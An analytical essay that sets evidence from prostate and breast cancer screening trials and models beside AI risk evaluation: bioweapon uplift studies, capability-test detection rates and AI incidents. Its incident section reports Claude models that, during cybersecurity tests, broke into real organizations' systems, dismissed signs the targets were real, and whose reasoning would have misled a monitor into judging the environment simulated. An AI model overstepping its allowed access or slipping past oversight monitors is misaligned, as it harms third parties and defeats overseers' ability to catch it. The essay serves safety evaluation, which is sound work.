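The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) followed 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries. Researchers invited one group to have a PSA test, every four years at most sites and every two years in Sweden, and did not invite the other group. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a median of 23 years, prostate cancer had killed about 1.4% of the men invited and 1.6% of the others, a relative reduction of 13% (95% interval 5% to 20%).

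Earlier reports from the same trial looked rather different. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the figures at 9 years, and *Prostate Cancer*, an evidence review for the USPSTF by Fenton, Weyrich and colleagues (2018), gives those at 13 years.

| Years of follow-up | Reduction in prostate cancer deaths | Men invited per death prevented | Extra men diagnosed per death prevented |
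|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 1,410 | 48 |
| 13 | 21% | 781 | 27 |
| 16 | 20% | 628 | 18 |
| 23 | 13% | 456 | 12 |

(For 16 years, *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer* cites an earlier estimate of 570 men invited. The table uses Roobol and colleagues' figure.)

The relative reduction shrank, probably because men had fewer than two rounds of testing on average and many of the later deaths came from cancers that arose after testing stopped. But the number of deaths prevented per 10,000 men invited tripled, from 7 to 22. The control group was also catching up on diagnoses, so the number of extra diagnoses per 1,000 men invited fell from about 34 at 9 years to 26 at 23 years (the last column divided by the one before it). A panel that judged the trial at 9 years saw a third of the benefit and all of the overdiagnosis, plus some cancers that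 looked overdiagnosed but had only been found earlier.

Results also varied between sites. At 13 years, only the Dutch and Swedish sites had a significant reduction in deaths. In Göteborg, Sweden, which had one of the more intensive schedules, researchers later estimated that screening prevented one death for every 217 men invited. The Dutch and Swedish sites also had more overdiagnosis than others. This pattern is consistent with more intensive screening preventing more deaths and causing more overdiagnosis, though the sites differed in other ways too.

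The American trial, PLCO, was supposed to answer the same question. Its researchers randomly assigned 76,683 men aged 55 to 74 to yearly PSA tests for six years or to their usual care. After almost 15 years, the death rate from prostate cancer was 4.8 per 10,000 men a year in the screening group and 4.6 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.24.

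Many men in PLCO's control group had PSA tests because usual care in the United States already included them. Fenton and colleagues report that about 46% of the control group had a routine test in any given year of the screening phase, compared with about 85% of the screening group. Suppose that regular testing lowers a man's risk of dying of prostate cancer by a quarter. Compared with no testing, the average risk would then be about 79% as high in the screening group and 88.5% as high in the control group. The ratio between them is 0.89, so the trial would measure a 25% reduction as 11%. PLCO's interval includes both 0.89 and 1, so the trial could not show whether testing had this benefit or none.

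Later work suggested that the overlap in testing between PLCO's two groups was larger than it had seemed. *Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Active Surveillance of Prostate Cancer* reports that more than 90% of the control group had a PSA test outside the trial, and concludes that this ruled out any interpretation of the study. That conclusion goes too far, because PLCO is still decent evidence that an organized yearly program adds little where most men get tested anyway. *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer screening?* cites modelling that adjusts for the differences between the two trials and finds both consistent with a 30% reduction in deaths.

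The British CAP trial tested the effect of a single invitation to take a PSA test. It randomly assigned 573 general practices, with 408,825 men aged 50 to 69, and about a third of the invited men took the test. At 10 years, prostate cancer deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. At 15 years, 0.69% of the invited group and 0.78% of the control group had died of prostate cancer, a small difference equal to about one death prevented for every 1,100 men invited.

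If the whole effect came from the third of men who took the test, that would be about 26 deaths prevented per 10,000 men tested, similar to ERSPC's figure per 10,000 men invited. But testing outside the trial makes this comparison uncertain too. *Prostate-specific antigen testing and opportunistic prostate cancer screening* estimates from English medical records that a man of the same age had a 36% chance of at least one screening test over those 15 years.

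### Reading the PSA trials in 2012, 2018 and 2026

In 2012, the USPSTF recommended against PSA testing, concluding with moderate certainty that the benefits did not outweigh the harms. At the time, early European results suggested that screening prevented roughly one death per 1,000 men, and American results suggested that it prevented none.

By 2018, the estimated benefit of screening in the European trial (ERSPC) had reached 1.3 deaths and about 3 cases of metastatic cancer prevented per 1,000 men. The American trial still showed no benefit. The USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2018), which raised the grade to C for men aged 55 to 69, treats the American trial as a comparison of organized and haphazard screening, an interpretation under which it no longer contradicts ERSPC. The harms had also changed, as the share of American men with low-risk prostate cancer who chose active surveillance over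 immediate treatment rose from about 10% in 2005–2009 to 40% in 2010–2013. ProtecT's ten-year results had since supported that choice.

The panel now had evidence of a larger benefit, an explanation for the null result, and a diagnosis that less often led to surgery. It is hard to say how much each mattered. The null result is probably the most relevant to AI developers. PLCO's control group had been getting PSA tests all along, and if the panel had given this more weight in 2012, it might have been less confident that the benefit was so small.

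The newest review came out in November 2026. Pillay and colleagues pooled 13 trials with 792,034 men, and McCrear (2026), in *PSA Screening at 20 Years*, summarizes what they found. For every 1,000 men invited to repeated screening from age 55 to 69, over 20 years there were:

- about 2 fewer deaths from prostate cancer
- about 6 fewer cases of metastatic cancer
- about 20 overdiagnosed cancers
- about 150 men with false positives.

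The reviewers had moderate certainty in the benefit. They found, with low certainty, that a single invitation has no important benefit, and they found no credible evidence that yearly tests work better than less frequent ones. The difference in CAP at 15 years is statistically significant, but a reviewer can reasonably call one fewer death per 1,100 invitations unimportant.

Cochrane's *Is a blood test (PSA) an effective screening method for prostate cancer?*, updated in May 2026, also estimates 2 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 1,000. Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, had found no significant effect in the 2013 version. The two reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Cochrane's estimate comes from ERSPC alone. Cochrane also reports that screening may prevent 5 deaths per 1,000 from all causes. Since prostate cancer accounts for only 2 of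 them, the other 3 are probably due to chance or to flaws in the trials.

The trials measured the harms much less well than the benefit. Of the 11 that compared an invitation with no invitation, one reported on quality of life and none on the side effects of treatment. The estimate of the benefit may also be out of date. Two professors quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a systematic review and meta-analysis looking at PSA-based screening* pointed out that most of the evidence predates the MRI scans doctors now use to decide who needs a biopsy. One added that the participants were mostly of European descent, or of unreported ethnicity, although Black men have a higher risk.

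People can disagree about what to do even when the evidence on deaths is good. *Guideline recommends regular prostate cancer screening for men* (Leiser, 2026) reports that the American Cancer Society now endorses a PSA test every two years from age 50 for men at average risk. Less than two weeks later, Roland Grad, who co-wrote the new review, told McCrear that doctors shouldn't do things to people without symptoms until there is good evidence that they should.

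### Mammography, and a trial of two rules

The first mammography trial began in New York in 1963, and others followed in Sweden, Canada and Britain. Together they suggest that inviting women for screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by about a fifth, although the two Canadian trials found no reduction. A review for the USPSTF's 2016 advice estimated that screening 10,000 women for ten years would prevent 21 deaths among women in their sixties, 8 among women in their fifties and 3 among women in their forties. For women in their forties, the relative reduction was 8%, with a 95% interval from a 25% reduction to a 2% increase, so the trials could not rule out that screening them had no effect.

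Evidence on screening women in their forties is limited because few women die of breast cancer at that age. The UK Age trial, set up in the 1990s to settle the matter, assigned about 54,000 women to yearly mammograms from around age 40 and compared them with about 107,000 women who waited for the national program to invite them from around age 50. In the first ten years, 83 women in the early group died of a breast cancer diagnosed during the trial's screening phase, compared with 219 in the other group. The death rate was a quarter lower in the early group, or about 5 fewer deaths per 10,000 women invited. After those ten years, the death rates hardly differed. The early reduction was substantial, but even with 160,000 women in the trial, a few dozen more or fewer deaths would have changed the conclusion.

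*WISDOM Randomized Trial Comparing Risk-Based Versus Annual Breast Cancer Screening* notes that there have been no large trials of mammography since the 1980s and 1990s, although treatment has improved. If better drugs now save some women whose cancers are found late, early detection probably prevents fewer deaths than it did. But a trial that withheld mammograms from half its participants would be hard to run today, because most American women expect to have them.

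WISDOM avoided that problem by comparing two rules for screening. Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to a mammogram every year or to a schedule based on their own risk. For the second group, the researchers estimated each woman's risk from her genes, the density of her breasts and other factors, and recommended one of four schedules:

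- For the highest risk (2% of the group), a scan every six months, alternating between mammography and MRI.
- For elevated risk (8%), a mammogram every year.
- For average risk (63%), a mammogram every two years.
- For low risk (27%), no screening until the woman turned 50 or her risk rose.

About 71% of the women in their forties were in the low-risk category, so the trial partly tested whether most women of that age can safely delay screening.

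Counting deaths would have required a much larger or longer trial, so the researchers counted cancers diagnosed at stage IIB or later, when the chance of survival is markedly worse. They agreed in advance to accept the risk-based rule if they could rule out 50 or more extra cases per 100,000 women a year. This limit was generous, since the annual group turned out to have only 48 cases per 100,000 and the rate could have roughly doubled without exceeding it. Over a median of 5.1 years, the risk-based group had 21 such cancers, compared with 31 in the annual group. The upper end of the 95% interval for the difference was about 4 extra cases per 100,000 women a year.

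The main reason for caution is that many women did not follow their schedules. Adherence was 45% to 60% in the early years and 20% to 30% later. Women at low risk often had mammograms anyway, and women in the annual group skipped some, which made the two groups more alike. The same problem in PLCO may have hidden a benefit of screening. WISDOM was designed to show that the new rule was no worse than annual screening, so having similar groups made the rule more likely to pass.

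The risk-based rule also failed to reduce biopsies, which was the other main aim. The risk-based group had 1,029 biopsies and the annual group had 943, a difference that could be due to chance, although the risk-based group had about 8% fewer mammograms. *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025), the announcement from the university that coordinated the trial, therefore slightly overstates the results. The trial suggests that risk-based screening is probably no worse than annual screening and involves slightly fewer mammograms. It provides no direct evidence about the USPSTF's advice, which is a mammogram every two years.

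### Uplift studies as the nearest thing to a trial

A benchmark score is like a detection rate. A model that outscores experts on questions about laboratory work clearly has some knowledge, but the score doesn't show whether anyone could do more harm with its help. An uplift study is closer to a trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare how well they do a dangerous task, or a harmless one that resembles it.

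The early uplift studies used written tasks. In January 2024, OpenAI published an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students, who answered questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic measured a much larger effect in a 2025 trial. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Plans from the internet group scored 25% on average, and those from the Opus 4 group scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The margin of error on each average was about 13 points. This result was one reason Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections.

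In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together simulate the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

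Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but chance could explain both differences. The AI group also got further, on average, through the steps of each task. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

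The participants' impressions were consistent with a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that required the most precision, and novices were unlikely to notice.

The study was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. If AI had doubled a success rate of 6.6%, a conventional test would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. PSA researchers had the same problem on a larger scale, so they recruited hundreds of thousands of men and waited decades for results.

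### Proxies, controls and old models

The participants in the laboratory study could use Claude Opus 4, the model that had multiplied scores by 2.5 in the planning trial. The two studies had different participants and tasks, and both results are uncertain enough that they could be compatible. But a developer who saw only the planning trial would worry more than one who saw only the laboratory study. Neither study measured harm; both used proxy outcomes, which researchers measure in place of what they care about.

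WISDOM also used a proxy, counting late-stage cancers rather than deaths, but researchers have followed many thousands of women from each stage and know roughly how many die. Nobody knows how much a better plan, or more success with cell cultures, raises the chance of an attack. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process. A person who did well in their study might still fail at those steps. AI might also help most with the parts they left out.

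Keeping a control group from using AI is increasingly difficult. Hong and colleagues had to block AI on both the device and the network, including the AI summaries that search engines now display. Even so, four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI to study, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. The overlap between groups was far smaller than in PLCO, but limiting it required 39 supervised sessions on borrowed laptops.

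Researchers also have to decide what the control group should represent. Comparing a new model with internet access but no AI shows how much all AI progress so far has added. Comparing it with the models people already use shows what releasing this one would add. If each new model adds a little, a developer that makes only the second comparison could find a small effect every time while the total becomes large. OpenAI's fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021 avoids this, but fewer and fewer people work with only those tools, so it will become harder to recruit a matching control group.

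AI results also go out of date faster than medical ones. The laboratory study ran from June to August 2025 and appeared in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 four months later. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. The PSA trials are also old, but prostate tumors grow no faster than they did in 1993, so researchers can still learn something about today's patients from a 23-year result.

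Even with more participants and newer models, these uplift studies would not show whether safeguards help. They randomize access to a model without safeguards, which helps to show how dangerous the model might be. In a screening trial, researchers randomize the response to the danger. They invite some people to be screened, treat the cancers they find, and check whether fewer of those invited die. An uplift study could begin to test safeguards by adding a third group that has the same model with its classifiers switched on. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, the safeguards would have removed the uplift, at least on the proxy task. Researchers could also compare two versions of a safeguard, much as WISDOM compared two screening schedules, to find out whether the less burdensome one is good enough.

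### Incidents and interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening test and before the next is due. Some of these tumors were missed by the test, and others grew quickly after it. Interval cancers are often dangerous. Esserman and colleagues cite a trial of women with stage II or III breast cancer in which screening had found only 20% of the tumors. Screening programs can count interval cancers to learn how much their tests miss.

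An incident involving an AI model can serve a similar purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required finding a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

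The four incidents are only partly comparable to interval cancers. They all occurred in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release, not in ordinary use after a model had been cleared. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. The audits had also missed a behavior rather than a capability. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could attack computer systems, but Anthropic was surprised by how they behaved when the target might be real. The incidents are therefore evidence about its alignment testing, and provide little evidence about whether its capability thresholds are in the right place.

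Anthropic's tests show how much a result depends on which situations are tested. Its first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic then built a kind of cybersecurity exercise it had never tried, which gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. All three models said they thought the exercise was a simulation, which it was, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

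Counting incidents is also harder than counting cancers, which doctors report to registries. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

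Anthropic then checked whether its safeguards would have blocked or detected the incidents. The models had run without the cybersecurity classifiers that protect its public products, as is standard in such tests. Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and a separate safeguard in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Unlike the uplift studies, this check tested whether acting would have changed the outcome, but it covered only three cases and Anthropic ran it on its own products.

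## Modelling the options that no trial has compared

For its 2024 advice on breast cancer screening, the USPSTF wanted to compare 36 ways of screening, which differed in when screening starts and stops, how often women have a mammogram, and which kind they have. The WISDOM trial followed 28,372 women for about five years to compare two. The UK Age trial had compared starting at about 40 with starting at about 50, but only with yearly mammograms in the early group, and no trial has made most of the other comparisons. So the panel commissioned simulations from CISNET (the Cancer Intervention and Surveillance Modeling Network), in which six research teams each use their own computer model to estimate the effects of the same schedules.

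### How the CISNET models work

Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Modeling to Compare Different Breast Cancer Screening Strategies*, describe the latest round. In outline, each team did the following:

1. Take a group of women born in 1980, who turned 40 in 2020, and follow them until they die.
2. Estimate how many would have breast cancer diagnosed at each age if nobody had mammograms. Registry figures include cancers that screening found, so five teams used a statistical method that removes the effect of mammography. The sixth projected forward from rates in 1975.
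3. Give each cancer a period during which a mammogram could find it before it caused symptoms.
4. Add the mammograms. The chance that one finds a cancer depends on the woman's age, the density of her breasts and the time since her last mammogram. These figures come from the records of American clinics.
5. Treat the cancers as American doctors treat them in practice, and let each woman die of breast cancer or of something else.
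6. Run the model again with no screening, and subtract.

The subtraction gives the number of deaths that screening prevents and the number of overdiagnosed cancers, which are the extra diagnoses in the screened run. This works because the same women can be simulated with and without screening, which is impossible with real women. The results still depend on the third step, because nobody can observe how long tumors stay hidden or how many would never grow. Each team picks assumptions that reproduce the cancers and deaths recorded in the United States, but more than one set of assumptions can do this.

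All six teams used the same figures for the underlying rate of cancer, the accuracy of mammograms, the effects of treatment and deaths from other causes, but they represented the disease differently. In two models, a mammogram helps only if it finds the cancer at an earlier stage. In three others, finding a smaller tumor within the same stage also helps. In the last, any cancer found by screening has a better outlook, even compared with other cancers at the same stage. The Stanford team left out DCIS, the abnormal cells confined to a milk duct.

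*Trade-Offs Between Harms and Benefits of Different Breast Cancer Screening Intervals*, which used three such models, explains why the usual way of testing a model, changing one input at a time, works badly here. If a team changes one assumption about tumor growth, the model no longer matches the national records, and its predictions no longer have that support. Comparing several models that match the records for different reasons is a better check. CISNET therefore reports the median of the six results, with the lowest and highest as a range.

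These are the 2024 results for some of the schedules, per 1,000 women screened, compared with no screening. All of these schedules use digital breast tomosynthesis, a newer kind of mammogram that builds a layered image from several X-rays.

| Schedule | Mammograms | Deaths averted (range) | Life-years gained | False-positive recalls | Overdiagnosed cancers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years, 50–74 | 11,208 | 6.7 (5.1–9.2) | 121 | 873 | 12 (4–33) |
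| Every 2 years, 40–74 | 16,116 | 8.2 (6.1–10.6) | 165 | 1,376 | 14 (4–37) |
| Every 2 years, 40–79 | 17,397 | 8.9 (6.9–12.5) | 174 | 1,440 | 17 (6–42) |
| Every year, 50–74 | 21,500 | 8.6 (7.0–10.1) | 156 | 1,277 | 18 (5–42) |
| Every year, 40–74 | 31,273 | 10.3 (8.5–13.1) | 217 | 2,096 | 21 (5–48) |

A false-positive recall means a woman without cancer has to come back for more imaging. Most rows have more than 1,000 such recalls per 1,000 women because a woman can have several over 35 years.

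Starting at 40 instead of 50, with a mammogram every two years until 74, averts 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women. It also leads to 503 more false-positive recalls, 65 more benign biopsies and 2 more overdiagnosed cancers. (The table seems to give 1.5 more deaths averted, but CISNET works out the difference within each model first and then takes the median.)

The estimates of extra deaths averted range from 0.9 to 3.2, but five of the six models gave between 0.9 and 1.5. The 3.2 came from the Georgetown and Albert Einstein model, which also found no extra overdiagnosis from starting at 40. The 0.9 came from the Wisconsin and Harvard model, which found 4 extra overdiagnosed cancers, the most of any. The models most and least favorable to early screening on deaths were therefore also the most and least favorable on overdiagnosis. The medians, 1.3 extra deaths averted and 2 extra overdiagnosed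 cancers, do not show that one model estimates about four overdiagnosed women for each death early screening averts, while another estimates none.

The six models' estimates of extra false-positive recalls hardly vary, from 493 to 506. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because all the teams took their false-positive rates from the same clinics. If those rates were wrong, all six estimates would be wrong and the range would be just as narrow. The range reflects how much the teams disagree about things nobody can observe, not how far their shared inputs might be off.

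### Dominated strategies and the efficiency frontier

A schedule is dominated if another achieves at least as much with fewer mammograms. A dominated schedule is the worse choice however a decision-maker weighs those benefits against the number of mammograms. In the table, a yearly mammogram from 50 to 74 averts 8.6 deaths with 21,500 mammograms, while one every two years from 40 to 79 averts 8.9 with 17,397. The two-yearly schedule also gains more life-years, so the yearly one is dominated on these medians.

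To find the rest, the researchers plot each schedule on a graph of benefit against number of mammograms. The efficiency frontier is the line along the top that joins the schedules with the largest extra benefit per extra mammogram. A schedule below the line uses more mammograms than its benefit requires. Further along the line, each additional gain takes more mammograms than the last. By the figures above, screening every two years from 50 to 74 takes about 93 mammograms for each life-year gained. Also screening women in their forties takes about 120 for each further life-year, and then switching to yearly mammograms takes about 295.

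Extending screening to women in their forties looks less attractive when the benefit is measured in deaths averted instead of life-years. The original program takes about 1,700 mammograms per death averted, and the extension takes about 3,800. Younger women have more years to lose, so counting life-years favors starting earlier. In the 2009 round, Mandelblatt, Cronin and colleagues found in *Effects of Mammography Screening Under Different Screening Schedules* that stopping later averted more deaths than starting earlier, but the order reversed in three of the six models when the benefit was measured in life-years.

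Which schedules are dominated also depends on which harm is plotted on the horizontal axis. The dominated yearly schedule leads to 1,277 false-positive recalls, fewer than the 1,440 from the schedule that dominates it. A woman who hated false alarms and didn't mind mammograms could reasonably prefer the dominated schedule.

The modelers can also put benefits and harms on one scale by subtracting time for each harm from the life-years gained. *Collaborative Modeling of the Benefits and Harms* (Mandelblatt, Stout and colleagues, 2016) subtracted about an hour for each mammogram and 3.7 days for the follow-up of a positive one, and the 2024 teams kept those weights. At 3.7 days each, the 503 extra recalls from starting at 40 subtract about 5 years of healthy life per 1,000 women from the 41 life-years gained. The 3.7 days is a judgment about how bad a false alarm is. If someone found it ten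 times worse, the loss would be 51 years, more than the gain. Such weights can also change which schedule comes out best. In a German analysis, *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, the most intensive schedule gained the most life-years, but screening every two years from 45 to 74 came out best after the researchers adjusted for quality of life.

The schedule that the USPSTF recommended in 2024, screening from 40 to 74, was not on the efficiency frontier. Trentham-Dietz and colleagues found five schedules that were efficient or nearly efficient, on both deaths averted and life-years gained, in at least five models. Four continue to age 79, and the fifth is the panel's earlier recommendation of screening every two years from 50 to 74. The 2024 schedule joined the list only when the researchers excluded every schedule that continues past 74. In the models, continuing to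 79 averts more than twice as many deaths per extra mammogram as starting at 40 does.

The panel followed the models in extending screening to women under 50, but not past 74, where it had no trials to support them. Karla Kerlikowske, who worked on the 2024 simulations, pointed out the contrast to KFF Health News (2023). By her figures, modelling suggests that screening the older women could avert 2.5 deaths per 1,000, more than the extension to younger women. The panel's position is consistent if trials have to show a benefit before models can be used to estimate its size, but it means the panel didn't base the schedule on the models alone.

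A frontier can include only schedules that someone has simulated. All 36 schedules were based on age, although the teams also simulated them separately for women with dense breasts or a higher risk. Later simulations in *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US* suggest that schedules based on each woman's risk could prevent at least as many deaths as screening everyone from 40 to 74, with fewer false-positive recalls.

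### What changed between 2009 and 2024

CISNET had modelled mammography for the panel twice before.

| | 2009 | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women simulated | Born in 1960 | Born in 1970 | Born in 1980 |
| Schedules compared | 20 | 8 | 36 |
| Treatment | Best available, for everyone | Best available, for everyone | As patients receive it in practice |
| Extra deaths averted per 1,000 by starting at 40, not 50 | 1 (1–2) | 1.0 (0.8–1.7) | 1.3 (0.9–3.2) |
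| USPSTF grade for women in their forties | C | C | B |

(The 2009 estimate is for yearly mammograms until 69. The later two are for a mammogram every two years until 74.)

For the 2016 round, the teams replaced film mammography with digital, divided tumors into molecular types and added newer drugs. For 2024, they updated the rate of breast cancer, which rose among women in their forties from 154.1 to 160.5 per 100,000 between 1999 and 2018. They also added tomosynthesis, which produces fewer false positives. This is partly why the extra false positives from starting at 40 fell from 576 to 503. Finally, they stopped assuming that every patient gets the best treatment. Trentham-Dietz and colleagues say that starting screening earlier partly makes up for treatment that falls short.

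These changes raised the estimated extra benefit only from 1.0 to 1.3 deaths averted per 1,000, and almost all of the 2016 range lies within the wider 2024 one. Cancer rates rose by about 4%, which on its own would turn 1.0 into 1.04 if deaths averted rise in proportion. The panel puts more weight on recent years. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024) cites an average increase of 2.0% a year from 2015 to 2019, along with the new modelling and the larger benefit for Black women, as reasons for judging the benefit to be moderate. The simulation results alone do not clearly explain the change from C to B, because a panel could have called the 2016 estimate of 1.0 moderate without reading its models very differently.

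### The dispute over the 2024 advice

The panel published its draft in May 2023. Woloshin, Jørgensen and colleagues replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with *The New USPSTF Mammography Recommendations* (2023), objecting to the "increasing reliance on complex statistical modeling" (quoted in a blog post, *JHU's Welch and Mammography Risk Modeling*, 2023). They argued that the results can depend heavily on assumptions, which often reflect what experts believe at the time.

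The Hospitalist (2023) reports that the critics also made two other points: there had been no new randomized trial of mammography for women in their forties since 2016, and deaths from breast cancer among women under 50 had halved in 30 years. They added that the models assume screening reduces breast cancer deaths by about 25%. The trials together show a reduction of about 16%, or 13% if one counts only those at low risk of bias, and they took place before the biggest improvements in treatment. Kerlikowske, a co-author of the simulations, also thought the panel had read too much into them. The Hospitalist reports that she, Jeffrey Tice and Laura Esserman, who led WISDOM, found the change "surprising" without new trial data.

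The charge that the models assume the benefit is partly right. The 25% reduction is a result the models calculate, and in the 2024 round it came to 25.4% for screening every two years from age 50 to 74. But every model assumes that treatment works better on a cancer found early, so it will almost always show some benefit. Modelers at Erasmus University, who run one of the six models, answered a similar complaint about a different study. In *Reply to*, a response to a critic's letter, Kregting, Sankatsing and colleagues (2022) said that modelling groups base their picture of the disease on high-quality data from trials and observational studies. This is a fair answer, but as Mandelblatt and colleagues had acknowledged in 2009, some of the teams used trial results to set up their models, so a match with the trials can't serve as an independent test of all six.

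Part of the gap between 25% and 16% comes from a difference in what the numbers measure. The CISNET teams assume that every woman has every mammogram on schedule. In a trial, as in PLCO, the measured effect shrinks when people don't follow their assignment. If 64% of the invited women attended, nobody in the control group had a mammogram and the women who stayed away had an average risk, a true reduction of 25% would show up as 16%. Attendance that low wouldn't be unusual, so it could explain the whole difference, although the real explanation may be something else.

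Assuming full adherence is sensible when a woman is deciding whether to follow a schedule, but less suitable for predicting how new advice will affect a country, where many women will skip mammograms, as they did in WISDOM. Woloshin also says that about 60% of American women in their forties already have regular mammograms. If they carry on as before, the new advice can affect only the other 40%, and the estimate of 1.3 deaths averted per 1,000 falls to about 0.5.

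Woloshin and colleagues estimated that over ten years 0.31% of women in their forties would die of breast cancer without mammograms and 0.23% with them, or about one fewer death per 1,000. That is a reduction of about a quarter, so they seem to have used the panel's assumption even though they dispute it. With the 13% reduction from the more reliable trials, screening would prevent about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 instead of 0.8. The panel's assumption therefore roughly doubles the estimated benefit, which matters, but they would oppose the advice even at the higher figure. They weigh that benefit against the 36% of women who would have at least one false alarm in ten years and the nearly 7% who would have one that led to a biopsy. Both sides put the benefit at around one death prevented per 1,000 women and disagree about whether that is enough to justify the advice.

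The panel answered that it uses models to complement trials, and only where trials have already shown that a service improves health. It believes they have shown this for mammography, although the trial evidence is weakest for women in their forties. The panel also pointed out that it had never said the harms outweighed the benefits for them. Its C grade had meant a small net benefit, so the question in 2024 was how large that benefit was, which the models are meant to estimate.

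The panel was also concerned that Black women are about 40% more likely than White women to die of breast cancer, but the models gave less support for starting screening at 40 on these grounds. Four of the teams simulated Black women separately, with lower benefits from treatment to reflect delays and poorer care. Starting at 40 instead of 50 averted 1.8 more deaths per 1,000 Black women and 1.3 more per 1,000 women overall. But the gap did not narrow, because the same schedule lowers the death rate for all women. Black women's death rate was 1.42 times the rate for all women with screening from 50 to 74, and 1.44 times with screening from 40 to 74. These results are consistent with Woloshin's argument that recommending the same thing to both groups could not close the gap. In the simulations, the ratio fell to 1.34 when Black women had yearly mammograms in their forties and then one every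 two years until 79, while other women kept to the standard advice. The panel did not recommend this, because no trial or observational study shows that yearly screening saves more lives in any group.

Canada's equivalent panel considered the same question in 2024 and kept the opposite advice in its draft. According to *Earlier screening, better outcomes*, the panel found too little evidence for routine screening of average-risk women in their forties and told them to discuss screening with their doctors.

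### A model of tests for dangerous capabilities

AI developers also have to choose among options that nobody has tried side by side, such as different thresholds and different amounts of testing on either side of them. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models part of this problem mathematically.

The paper places every AI system on a single scale of danger. Each test also has a place on the scale, and a system can pass only the tests at or below its true level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated, so it is a lower bound. OpenAI treats its own results the same way. The quality of the bound depends on the test-sensitivity function, the paper's term for the rate at which testing detects danger at each level of the scale. The rate is high where evaluators have many good tests and close to zero where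 they have few or poor ones.

Suppose that a system has moved past the threshold. The chance that the evaluator notices is

chance of noticing = 1 − e^(−A)

where e is about 2.718 and A is the total test sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. If the sensitivity is the same throughout, A is simply the rate multiplied by the distance. With a rate of 2 per level, an evaluator has an 86% chance of noticing a system one level past the threshold. With a rate of 0.5, the chance is 39%.

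Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 of a ten-level scale and let systems become more dangerous by one level per time step. Rates of 2 and 0.5 levels per step give the same results. Evaluators with the better tests notice the crossing after half a step on average. Those with the weaker tests take about one and a half steps, and in just under 10% of cases they still haven't noticed when systems reach the top of the scale.

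The researchers then model a case in which testing nearly stops at level 6, as if nobody had paid for harder tests. The evaluators with weak tests now miss the crossing 40% of the time. Those with strong tests miss it about 10% of the time, because they have good coverage just past the threshold. But if the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, both groups miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. A developer can therefore have excellent tests for everything below its threshold and still have little chance of learning that a model has crossed it.

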